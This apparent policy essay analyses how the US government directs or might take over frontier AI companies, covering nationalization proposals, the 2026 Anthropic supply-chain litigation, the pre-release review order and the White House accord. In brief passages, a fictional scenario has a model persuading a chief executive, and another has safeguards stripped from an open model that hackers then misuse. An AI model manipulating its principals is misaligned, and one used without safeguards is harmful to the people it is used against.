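A competing forecast is that the US government won't create a single project because it would be very hard to set up and the government doesn't need one. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) estimates that buying the companies at market value would cost trillions of dollars, and expects that seizing them would provoke fierce legal and political resistance. Google and Meta also build their models into their other businesses, so the government could not easily buy their AI labs without buying the rest of the company. A takeover could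 also crash the stock market, because hopes for AI support the share prices of the technology firms that make up about a third of the S&P 500.

The law is a second obstacle. As Belfield reads it, the Defense Production Act mainly lets the government have its orders filled first, which falls far short of taking over a company. A third obstacle is ideological, since American officials have assumed for decades that private competition produces better technology than state management. But the most important obstacle to nationalization is that smaller measures may be enough. The government can demand reports, station inspectors inside companies, license large training runs, restrict customers and take seats on boards. In 2008 it even replaced the chief executives of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two mortgage companies, while private shareholders kept their stock. In this kind of soft nationalization,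 officials add controls one at a time as their worries grow.

Events since 2024 best fit the claim about smaller measures. According to The Cairo Review, President Trump's executive order of June 2026 rejected licensing and set up a voluntary scheme that gives the government access to new models for 30 days before release. Officials then temporarily restricted Anthropic's Fable 5, which the company had judged ready for the public. In both cases, the government gained influence without taking ownership. The Fable 5 case also shows that officials who prefer free markets can quickly set that preference aside when they are alarmed.

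The US government has not tried to take over a leading AI company, so the legal and financial obstacles are untested. But a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence, which The Cairo Review interprets as contingency planning.

The comparison unfairly favors the forecast of gradual control, because almost anything a government does to an AI company confirms it, while the date Aschenbrenner named hasn't arrived. Both forecasts could come true, because a government that already has inspectors, security clearances and priority over computing power would find it much easier to carry out a merger after a crisis than a government starting from nothing.

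### An allied partnership

Belfield himself proposes a partnership between the US government, its democratic allies and the leading Western AI and chip companies. It would build the largest computing clusters and train frontier models on them, up to and including AGI. He considers the F-35 fighter programme the closest precedent. A private company led that programme, and allies joined in tiers, with their contributions determining what technology they received and when. He admits the programme is notorious for delays and overspending.

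The partnership would start with a pilot in which governments order the next generation of AI chips in advance, build one cluster in the United States and train one model. If that worked, they would pay for a larger cluster, and so on every year or two. American security agencies would guard the site. Users in member countries could access the finished model over the internet, or the partnership could send the weights to licensed companies and agencies abroad.

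In a later phase, the partnership would absorb the remaining private and national projects. Belfield would have chipmakers sell their best chips to the partnership first, and eventually perhaps only to the partnership for a set period, rather than ban anyone from training frontier models. A company that stayed out could still build smaller models or adapt the partnership's.

He acknowledges that this would concentrate power further, "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one", and would need strong scrutiny from Congress and the courts. He counters that costs are already concentrating the field, and that in 2024 only four or five technology giants and their partners could afford to compete. That is true, but four companies can each give a government a different answer. Whether one project would be safer than several is a separate dispute.

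Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. The allied project comes first on legitimacy, safety, avoiding a race, keeping the peace and resisting misuse, second on security and last on feasibility. These are his judgements, and several depend on the allies having real influence. He doubts they would get votes. The US government would probably consult them and then decide. Their main protection would be the threat to leave, which could have some influence because the Netherlands makes the machines that print advanced chips and Taiwan makes the chips. However, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea also rely on the United States for defence against China, and might not dare to make that threat.

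### Centralised and decentralised scenarios

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* sets out five scenarios that vary in how fast AI improves and whether one actor dominates development or several compete. "Arms race" comes closest to Aschenbrenner's forecast. In 2026 a fictional company, FrontierAI, shows the National Security Council a model that finds unknown flaws in widely used software. The President sets up a secret partnership that works in government-owned data centres disconnected from the internet. FrontierAI wants to be the only partner, but the President brings in all three leading companies. About 200 employees and officials know about the project, and the other staff hear vague lies.

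The secrecy is meant to keep the partnership hidden from China, but China finds out quickly, merges its own companies into a consortium with the state, and in 2027 steals FrontierAI's weights with the help of an employee. The weights are still on the company's servers because the government data centres are unfinished. American officials keep quiet about the theft. When Congress finally holds hearings, executives and officials defend the partnership together and reveal very little, so the American public and its legislators stay uninformed longer than China does.

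In "Take-off", which is less centralised, Washington and Beijing back national champions because they think state-run projects would be cumbersome. American officials join company boards, and the National Security Agency vets researchers. The companies accept this as better than regulation. By 2028 the President worries about how much power FrontierAI has accumulated, but he can't simply order it to share. He offers contracts and fewer legal hurdles if it releases its best model to the public through an online service. The chief executive resists until the model persuades him.

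Fusion hardly arises in "Plateau", where progress stalls and small models spread widely, because no company has anything a state can't get elsewhere. Even so, in one ending a research collective breaks the safeguards on a freely available model, uncensored versions spread online, and hackers use them against shops, transport firms and town halls. The scenario's premise also looks doubtful since Anthropic claimed in 2026 that its Mythos model outperforms people at some cybersecurity tasks.

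One ending of "Diplomacy", the scenario of international agreement, contains a more cautious arrangement. FrontierAI runs research agents for government-approved projects, but only on isolated machines that the Department of Energy operates, while another agency monitors them continuously. The arrangement is a twelve-month trial, which generals in both countries treat as a chance to get ahead.

### National laboratories under democratic control

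Fear of China or of theft motivates most of these plans. Schneier and Sanders (2026) instead appeal to the public interest in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*. They argue that both companies began with a promise to develop AI for humanity's benefit, but market incentives led them to protect investor value instead. They also argue that expensive models lose their value within months as cheaper competitors catch up. If investors conclude that the companies can't make a lasting profit, Schneier and Sanders want the government to nationalize them as they fail.

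Schneier and Sanders would split each company in two. The part that develops models would become a public agency modelled on the national laboratories and overseen by Congress. The data centres would be run much like electricity or water utilities, with local or regional owners and regulated prices. The most important models could then be open to inspection, free of advertising and trained only on properly licensed data. Their developers would aim to make them useful to society and would no longer pursue AGI, which Schneier and Sanders consider fanciful. They note that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already run public AI laboratories.

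The proposal relies on waiting for the companies' price to fall, so it depends more on future events than the other plans do. OpenAI and Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in June 2026 amid talk of trillion-dollar valuations, and by that autumn neither had failed. If they did fail because rivals were giving away equally good models, the public would be buying laboratories whose products it could already get for free. The better reason to buy them would then be to gain their staff. But Schneier and Sanders would put researchers on civil service pay and let those who were dissatisfied leave, and Google or Meta might hire the best of them.

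During the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to Futurism, though he added that this didn't seem very likely on the current trajectory. Casey Newton, a technology journalist, thought that Altman did not want the government to nationalize AI companies, at least for the time being.

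### Who could refuse whom

The designs leave much undecided, especially the choice of leaders. Any answers the table gives for The Project follow from the comparison with defence contractors.

| Design | Who appoints the leaders | Who holds the weights | What becomes of the executives | Which tests it passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Project | The companies, under government direction | The merged project, under military-grade security | They become contractors | None reliably after the merger |
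| Gladstone AI's plan | Undecided, but leaders answer to elected officials | The project, in new secure data centres | They stay on as partners, and overseers can bypass them | Outside scrutiny, if Congress gets real access |
| Allied partnership | Undecided, with the US government making the main decisions | The partnership, and possibly licensed bodies abroad | They keep their companies and share the profits | All three during the pilot, mainly outside scrutiny later |
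| "Arms race" | The companies, within a project the President sets up | The companies, then government data centres | They stay, and defend the project before Congress | The state can refuse any one company |
| "Take-off" | The companies, with officials on their boards | The companies | They stay and bargain with the President | The company can refuse the state |
| Schneier and Sanders | The government, with oversight by Congress | Public agencies | They get no payoff | The state can refuse, and outsiders can contest |

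The Project and the later phase of Belfield's partnership come close to fusion even though private shareholders still own the companies, because the state would have no other supplier. "Arms race" is slightly further from fusion because the President insisted on three companies, although they share their research and may soon have little to compete over.

Full public ownership makes it clearest who is in charge, but it also removes a company's ability to refuse the government. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon in early 2026, but the President would normally fire the head of a federal agency who did the same. Schneier and Sanders rely on Congress to prevent abuse, but the executive branch runs most federal agencies, and Congress would have to write limits on surveillance into the law that created the new laboratories. Their plan does leave other AI companies in business, so critics of the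 government could still buy models from them, and engineers could leave to work for them.

### The Manhattan Project and the national laboratories

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI. The original Manhattan Project is a poor model of accountability. Belfield recounts that the government paid for the atomic bomb through an account hidden from Congress, the Cabinet and the Vice President. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had first claim on scarce materials. The public never debated whether to build or use the weapon, and the secrecy did not keep Soviet spies out. Britain and Canada contributed scientists and research, but the United States shut them out of the decisions and denied them the bomb after the war.

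The Manhattan Project's treatment of companies is more encouraging. DuPont built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, and left soon after the war. The University of California managed Los Alamos under a contract, while the government owned the site and the weapons. The United States still runs most of its national laboratories this way: a contractor employs the scientists, and the government can give the contract to someone else, as it did at Los Alamos in 2006 and 2018. The government also founded a second weapons laboratory at Livermore in 1952, partly to give Los Alamos a competitor. The government and its contractors could therefore each refuse to work with the other, and the government had another source of expert advice, although classification kept most outsiders away.

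AI companies are in a much stronger position than DuPont was. The state started the bomb project and owned what came out of it, whereas private companies already own the best models, employ the researchers and control most of the computers. DuPont could give up plutonium and go back to making nylon, but OpenAI or Anthropic would lose its business if it handed over frontier AI. The government was also the only possible customer for the bomb, so no investors were waiting for a return.

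The New Atlantis, citing Aschenbrenner, puts the Manhattan and Apollo projects at 0.4% of US economic output in their most expensive years, equivalent to about $100 billion today. By Harris and Harris's figure, cloud companies were already spending three times that on infrastructure in 2025. Everyone Harris and Harris consulted agreed that a superintelligence project would use too much power for the government to hide it, even in the desert.

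People who expect a government project tend to cite nuclear weapons and space flight as precedents, and *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* treats private leadership in AI as a departure from that pattern. *an ai manhattan project is not inevitable*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, instead cites electricity, steel and computing, which armies can't fight without but whose production the government left mostly to private companies. The essay also lists the internet, which supports its argument less well because it began as a US defence project and only later passed to private companies. AI resembles electricity in its range of uses, but it would more closely resemble the bomb if one model could give its owner a decisive military advantage. Officials would probably have to judge whether a model could do that before there was proof.

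## Government control without ownership: the United States in 2025 and 2026

The US government can direct an AI company without owning any of it. It can write conditions into a contract, tell other firms to stop using the company's product, forbid exports, or ask to see a model before its release. President Trump gave up some of this influence at the start of his second term in January 2025, when he revoked President Biden's order making developers report their largest training runs. In May 2025 his administration dropped a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced models that companies keep private. A year later the administration was fighting Anthropic in court over the uses of its Claude models, and Trump had signed an order for government review of new models. PPC Land (2026) describes that order as reviving a safety review he had abolished 17 months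 earlier.

### What each tool permits

Contract terms are the simplest tool. A department can ask for any use the law allows, and a company that dislikes the terms can decline the work. The government can normally end a contract whenever it likes, provided it pays for the work already done. Courts rarely tell the government what to buy, but the Supreme Court held in 1996 that the First Amendment gives contractors some protection against losing government work because of what they say in public. A judge may therefore have to decide whether a company lost its contract for rejecting a term or for criticising a policy.

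The Defense Production Act goes further, because a company can't simply decline an order under it. The President can require a firm to accept defence contracts and fill them ahead of other orders, and can allocate materials, services and facilities. Wilful refusal is a crime. The maximum fine of $10,000 is trivial for a frontier AI company, but the possible year in prison would probably worry its executives more. The act also lets the government demand information from industry, and Biden relied on this power to require reports on training runs. The original act also included a power to requisition property, which Congress let lapse in 1953.

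It is unclear whether the act could force a company to change a model. The regulations let a supplier reject an order for something it doesn't supply. The government could argue that Claude without usage limits is the product Anthropic already sells, with a few contract clauses removed. Anthropic could answer that it has trained some of the limits into the model, so removing them would mean making a new product. A president who used the act to close several companies' AGI projects, as happens in AI 2027, would face a bigger obstacle. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the country's steel mills during the Korean War, because Congress had not authorised the seizure.

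A supply chain designation excludes a supplier instead of compelling it to deliver. One relevant statute is section 3252, a military procurement law concerning the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. To use the 2018 act against Anthropic, the Secretary of War formally found that the risk was significant, that removal was necessary for national security, and that no milder measure was reasonably available. Companies can challenge a designation in court, where judges decide whether their conduct fits the statute's definition of risk.

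Export law applies to AI because a company can export weights and technical knowledge as well as machines. The Commerce Department can require a licence before a company sends controlled technology abroad or shares it with a foreigner inside the United States. It can also tell a single company by letter that a particular product needs a licence, without publishing a rule, and the public may not learn of the letter unless the company discloses it. Congress exempted these decisions from most of the ordinary law on judicial review, so a company that sues is largely limited to constitutional objections. Of all these tools, export rules probably give judges the fewest grounds for overruling the government.

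In June 2026 Trump set up a release review, an inspection of AI models before they are released to the public. It depends on the companies' consent, so there is no order for a court to strike down. But a company that sells to the Pentagon and needs export licences may find it unwise to refuse, and a court would struggle to identify such pressure, let alone stop it.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

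Anthropic was an important military supplier when it fell out with the Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense since 2025. It held a $200 million contract and was the first frontier company to run its models on classified government networks, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). The department had also signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI and xAI in 2025, so it had other suppliers.

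The dispute was over Anthropic's prohibitions on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", which it had kept when it loosened its terms for national security customers. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) follows the court's account of what happened next. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave him until the 27th to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on the 26th.

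In a public statement, Amodei argued that current models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons. He also pointed out that the government can legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could combine these records into a picture of anyone's life. A promise to use Claude only for lawful purposes would therefore not have ruled out the surveillance Anthropic feared. Amodei said the department had threatened both to designate the company a supply chain risk and to invoke the Defense Production Act to make it drop the limits. He called these threats contradictory because the first implied that Claude was a danger and the second that it was essential to national security.

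On 27 February, Trump and Hegseth announced on social media that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. The same night, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the department's classified networks. OpenAI accepted use of its models for all lawful purposes, and said the contract contained limits on domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Those limits relied mainly on existing laws and department policies, whereas Anthropic had wanted to forbid some uses that the law permits. Within days, after public criticism, OpenAI and the department added wording on the surveillance of Americans.

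Hegseth made his formal determination under the 2018 act on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice by email the next day. On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove the company's products "as soon as practical", and within 180 days. Contractors also had to stop using them in work for the department. Hegseth had found that an urgent national security interest required immediate action, but the order allowed the department to keep using Claude until early September. The long deadline suggests that the department needed time before it could do without Claude.

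Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the department had used both statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin set aside the designation under section 3252 on 27 August. Besides the ruling on retaliation, she held that the statute did not fit the facts because it requires an adversary who engages in sabotage or subversion. According to the National Law Review, the court did not think this described a company enforcing contract limits in good faith.

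On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result under the 2018 act. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that Anthropic had "manipulated" Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks. Anthropic argued that the statute must be aimed at people with bad motives, because it also refers to sabotage and malicious conduct. The majority disagreed, reasoning that the statute covers what a supplier does to a product, regardless of motive.

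The majority also had a practical worry, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Claude had already declined some tasks from government users, and Anthropic and the department had disagreed about whether their contract barred using Claude in an overseas military operation. Katsas wrote that the department could reasonably fear that a "critical defense system" running on Claude might "fail to engage". Officers do need to know when a weapon will work, but Anthropic had stated its limits openly, so the department could have bought something else for systems where those limits mattered. Instead, it barred its contractors from using Claude in any of their work for it, including work unrelated to weapons or surveillance.

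Judge Karen Henderson made a similar point in dissent. She argued that Congress passed the 2018 act to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and did not have in mind an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. She warned that a contractor would now have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk being labeled a national security threat. Every frontier company trains its models to refuse some requests, so if motive is irrelevant, as the majority's reading implies, the department could use the same argument against any of them. OpenAI is safe from this mostly because the department is satisfied with its terms.

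The majority also rejected Anthropic's free speech claim. It found that the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for its advocacy on AI policy. Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, made this distinction look less clear when he celebrated the ruling on X, writing that "no private company will insert their opinions in the chain of command". The full court may still rehear the case, so both the ruling and its broad reading of "manipulate" could change.

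On the tests of fusion, the state and the company could each refuse the other. The state had other suppliers and six months to switch, and Anthropic is the clearest American example of a frontier company refusing the state. Anthropic lost much more than the contract, because defence contractors also had to drop Claude from their government work. Outsiders could follow the dispute in unusual detail, mostly because of the lawsuits and because Anthropic spoke out. No judge examined the other companies' negotiations with the department as closely.

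### A voluntary review with a secret threshold

The executive order of 2 June 2026 covers AI that is good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In an earlier draft, which Politico published on 22 May, the government asked for 90 days of access to the most capable models. According to PPC Land, Trump was due to sign that version in late May but postponed it after industry objections, including from David Sacks, the former AI czar. The signed order reduces the requested access to at most 30 days. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) presents the change as a concession to business.

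The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up the review. They had to create a classified process for measuring a model's cyber abilities and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. Developers can ask whether a model they are still building will qualify. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The developer and the government then choose together which partners get early access.

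The government therefore sees a model before the company's first outside customers do, and has a say in who those customers are. The order tells officials to help operators such as hospitals, small banks and local utilities obtain security tools, including covered models in some cases. These operators could benefit if they were able to fix their software before criminals obtained an equally capable model. The order also creates a clearing house to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of repairs.

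One clause of the order rules out reading its section on frontier models as a basis for mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting". heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* (2026) doubts that companies are free to stay out and calls them "voluntold". It also warns that, because of the secrecy, a company that has joined the scheme but doesn't ask about a particular model might underestimate its abilities, release it, and break its commitment without knowing. Asking in advance reduces that risk but gives the NSA an early view of what the company is building.

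In June, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis from the Washington lobbying firm BGR, reported a fear that the voluntary system would later become mandatory. It also suggested that Sacks had delayed the order but that nearly the same document was then signed. That is a little unfair to him, because the cut from 90 days to 30 matters in an industry where a rival can release a better model within weeks. But the signed order kept the secret threshold and the joint choice of partners.

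Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each publicly called the order an important step. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, added that safety frameworks should develop "through democratic institutions" with technical expertise and broad input. The process that followed had much less broad input than technical expertise. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that the White House met Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 3 and 4 August to review the voluntary framework. The companies reportedly edited the draft.

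The companies helped write the terms of their own supervision, and there are good reasons to let them. They know how long a test takes, how to give officials access without exposing the weights, and which promises their engineers can keep. Regulators often ask an industry to comment on draft rules, but in ordinary federal rule-making the agency publishes the draft, anyone can object, and the agency has to answer the main objections. Smaller AI developers, hospitals and civil liberties groups had no comparable chance here. The arrangement resembles regulatory capture, but the security agencies also gained early access to the models, which they wanted.

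On paper, a company can stay out, and the government can decline to designate a model or to suggest any partners. Outsiders can read the order but not the classified threshold, and the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. If the NSA exempted a model that should have qualified, or applied the threshold more strictly to a company the administration disliked, a journalist could not detect it by comparing the decision with the rule. Classifying the threshold can still be sensible, because publishing the test might help attackers learn what to look for or help a developer keep a model's score just below the threshold. Congress's intelligence committees could inspect the threshold without that risk, but the order does not provide for this.

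### Orders to withhold a model

In mid-2026, Anthropic temporarily blocked access to its Mythos and Fable models under a government order, after Amazon reportedly warned about a model's safeguards. The order made it clearer that companies' cooperation with the government was not entirely voluntary. Even before the order, Anthropic offered Mythos only to selected partners.

The June order's clause against compulsory licensing did not prevent this. The clause limits only what officials can do under the order's section on frontier models, and doesn't affect their powers under other laws. An instruction to block access would need a basis in one of those laws, such as export law. Such an instruction has much the same effect on the company as refusing it a licence.

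Anthropic complied with this order, although it had refused Hegseth. Hegseth wanted the company to supply something, so it could refuse and accept the loss of a customer. Here the government wanted it to withhold something, and Anthropic would have risked breaking the law by going ahead. It also had its own reasons to want a working safeguard before the public used the model. Its compliance is therefore poor evidence that it had lost its independence, but does suggest that a frontier company has less room to refuse an order about release than a request from a customer.

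The government intervened more mildly in the release of GPT-5.6, which OpenAI first gave only to partners the government had approved. If officials can reject a partner and the company feels obliged to accept their decision, the government has some control over whom the company sells to, even though the June order describes joint selection of partners as collaboration. A company may still welcome help in deciding which banks or power companies need a model first.

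Firms left off the list are also at a disadvantage, because a security company with early access can find flaws and sell its services while its competitors wait. An excluded competitor can't check whether the government applied a fair standard unless the standard is public, and the June order gives it no right to sue. Early access could become a favour that officials grant to friendly firms. The limited release of GPT-5.6 doesn't establish that officials used it this way, but outsiders would have trouble telling if they had.

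In both episodes the government could refuse what the company wanted, at least for a time. OpenAI and Anthropic kept their ownership, management and most of their customers, and neither episode gave officials a permanent role in the company's decisions. Customers could see that a model was missing or that others had it first. Judging whether the danger justified the delay is harder, because publishing a detailed account of how to bypass a model's safeguards would also show people how to do it.

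### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, Trump invited nearly two dozen technology executives to lunch at the White House to discuss the risks of AI. He and representatives of six companies signed an accord formally titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia, which makes most of the chips the others use.

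Each company promises four layers of control:

- It monitors its models during training and use, above all for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry. It also ensures that the models do not break into computer systems in ways nobody intended.
- An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that staff fix any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
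- A committee of independent board members receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and oversees the repairs.

This is roughly how large companies guard against errors in their accounts, with staff controls, internal audit, an outside auditor and a board committee. Its advantages are that the engineers who build a system no longer have the last word on its safety, and that directors can't easily claim afterwards that nobody told them about a problem. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes Zuckerberg calling it a "significant positive step" that the head of every major American laboratory had agreed to several layers of audit.

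Financial audit, however, works because the law backs it. Publicly traded companies must publish audited accounts, common standards define what an auditor checks, and regulators can punish an auditor who ignores problems. The accord has none of this. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, points out that it does not name a common auditor appointed by the government or specify a testing method. Its four layers do not require anyone to publish an auditor's findings. Each company can choose its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to please the company. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms of the day as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that the accord adds no new regulatory requirements, and Trump could only call it "morally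 binding".

The accord creates no joint oversight body. No government official sits on the board committees, and the reports go to company directors. Only the companies agreed to meet regularly and set safety standards. Trump's signature added publicity and perhaps some pressure, but it gave the government neither information nor a veto. The accord is therefore further from fusion than the June framework, under which officials handle the models.

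Both sides can still refuse each other under the accord, mainly because neither has made the other an enforceable promise. The full text is public, unlike the NSA's threshold, but people can't check whether a company is keeping its word unless the company or its auditor chooses to disclose it. Regular meetings could also make the companies less willing to criticise one another, and the public sometimes first hears of a fault from a rival. But a shared standard could make it easier to see which company falls short, provided somebody publishes the results.

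The signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Their six signatures would give legislators a useful starting point, because a company would find it awkward to oppose a law requiring what it says it already does. But the accord could also delay such a law if companies and the White House persuade Congress that the problem is under control. Which effect is stronger will depend on whether anyone can verify that the audits are real.

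### Jay Clayton's Super Intelligence Force

Five days after the accord, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Trump's announcement, quoted in Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026), presented the force as a follow-up to the accord. Clayton was a corporate lawyer for more than two decades, then chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock market regulator, and later a federal prosecutor in New York. He had been in charge of the intelligence agencies for only two months when Trump gave him the additional job.

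The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office; and Emil Michael from the Department of War. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, adds Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move*. None of the named leaders is a company executive. The force will consult companies, along with consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

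The force has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should do. *The Task Force Is Real* (The White Rabbit Report, 2026), a newsletter post that draws on a charter Politico obtained, says that the report will also cover civil liberties, standards for models and overregulation, and that the force may extend the deadline. *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (STL.News, 2026), citing Reuters, adds that the force will examine how companies report hacks and other AI incidents, and how the government could use its existing powers to respond better. None of these tasks gives the force power to license a model or punish a company.

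The body could still matter because of who sits on it. Ferguson's commission enforces competition and consumer protection law, including against AI companies. He now also helps lead this body, whose stated purpose is to keep America ahead in AI, and he reports to the White House in that role. Michael welcomed the court's decision against Anthropic and now helps coordinate the government's dealings with the company and its rivals. An official who wants something from a company can mention contracts, investigations and access to models in one conversation. Coordination can make government more competent, but it also means that a company that has displeased one department will find it harder to get support from another.

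Clayton's remarks contain the same tension. He has promised a "cop on the beat" but also told the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high". An official who believes the second statement will hesitate to stop the leading American company, even when it breaks a rule.

On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force, which Attorney General Todd Blanche said would "facilitate our partnership" with Clayton. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reports that the task force's targets include foreign states, criminal organisations, and people or companies engaged in fraud. The White Rabbit Report describes an internal memo of 13 October that gives the task force a wider job: acting as the department's main contact with Clayton's force, coordinating AI cases, advising on legislation that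 promotes innovation "without burdensome regulation", and taking over a unit founded in January to challenge state AI laws in court.

If that account is accurate, the new unit could weaken state legislatures as an external check. They have been among the few outside bodies willing to regulate frontier companies while Congress hesitated. Judges would still decide whether a state law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution, but the state would have to pay to defend its law against the Justice Department, and that prospect could discourage other states from passing their own.

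### A federal definition and a new Congress

The name of the force comes from another order that Trump signed on the day of the accord. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* gives the full text. The order requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" wherever the law permits. For now, the new term has the same legal meaning as the old one, because the order uses the existing statutory definition of AI. "Super Intelligence" in a federal document can therefore refer to ordinary AI software.

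The order also gave the President's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new definition for Congress to enact. The adviser must also say whether the new term should change or replace the statutory meaning of AI, and which other laws would need amending. A definition that covered only systems more capable than people might leave today's models outside a law on superintelligence, while a broad one could bring ordinary software under it. The adviser must submit the proposal to the President, and the order does not require either of them to publish it. But a bill would have to become public before Congress could pass it, so the definition would stay secret for less time than the NSA's threshold.

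Trump has tried to extend the term beyond the government. In late November he said the SEC would soon make it mandatory, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026). SEC staff could question companies that use another word in their filings, but a binding requirement would probably need a formal rule with an analysis of its costs. Companies could also challenge it as compelled speech under the First Amendment. Musk has already corrected himself from "AI" to "SI" at a White House event. The word itself hardly matters, but a company that changes its vocabulary to protect its contracts might yield to the government on other things too.

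Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November midterm elections, and in one exit poll 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Members of both parties support bills that would require frontier developers to adopt a risk framework. Such a law could replace voluntary promises with published duties that courts can apply. It could also give the executive branch the power over releases that the June order disclaims, so who may refuse whom would matter as much as how strict the rules are. Trump can veto any bill, and Crowell & Moring expect divided government to leave the scope and timing of legislation uncertain.

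## Government shareholdings in AI companies

Since 2025 the US government has also bought stakes in private companies, which it had previously done mostly in wars and financial crises. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* counted 43 deals worth about $30 billion by October 2026. That year politicians and executives proposed that the public also receive shares in frontier AI companies. Whether this would fuse company and state depends more on the rights attached to the shares than on how many the government holds.

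### Income, votes and special rights

Shares can give their owner income, votes and special rights. Income comes from dividends or from selling the shares for more than the owner paid. Votes let the owner help elect directors and approve mergers. Special rights, such as a veto, a guaranteed board seat or access to confidential information, usually come from a separate agreement. A government can have any one of the three with little or none of the others.

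The US government's stake in the chipmaker Intel is mainly financial. In August 2025 the government received 433.3 million shares, or 9.9% of the company, in exchange for $8.9 billion in funding that it had already awarded but not yet paid, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump seriously considering US stake in Nvidia, report says*. This made it Intel's largest shareholder. But the holding is passive, with no board seat and no governance or information rights, according to Intel's filing as summarised in Hindustan Times' *Trump administration eyes Nvidia equity stake amid China chip security concerns*. The government also agreed to vote with Intel's board on most questions. In October 2026 the Commerce Department offered $389 million to four semiconductor and energy companies for non-voting minority stakes, as Mediafax's *Guvernul SUA va deveni acționar în patru companii private* reports.

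The golden share in US Steel brings the government no income, but lets the President veto decisions such as moving the headquarters out of Pittsburgh or shifting production abroad. In September 2025 US Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, after the administration reportedly threatened to use the veto.

Chinese state-backed investors have bought small stakes in the country's technology companies. In 2021 one bought 1% of a Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and appointed one of the subsidiary's three directors. In 2023 another bought 1% of a media subsidiary of Alibaba. The income from such a stake is trivial, and the other two directors can outvote the state's director, but that director hears about plans before the company carries them out, and the others know that the state can withdraw the company's licences. A 1% stake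 with a board seat probably gives a government more control than the US government gets from its 9.9% of Intel. It is hard to say how much of that control comes from the stake, because Chinese authorities already had other ways to steer these companies. The board seat mainly lets them raise objections early and in private, so outsiders see even less of the government's influence.

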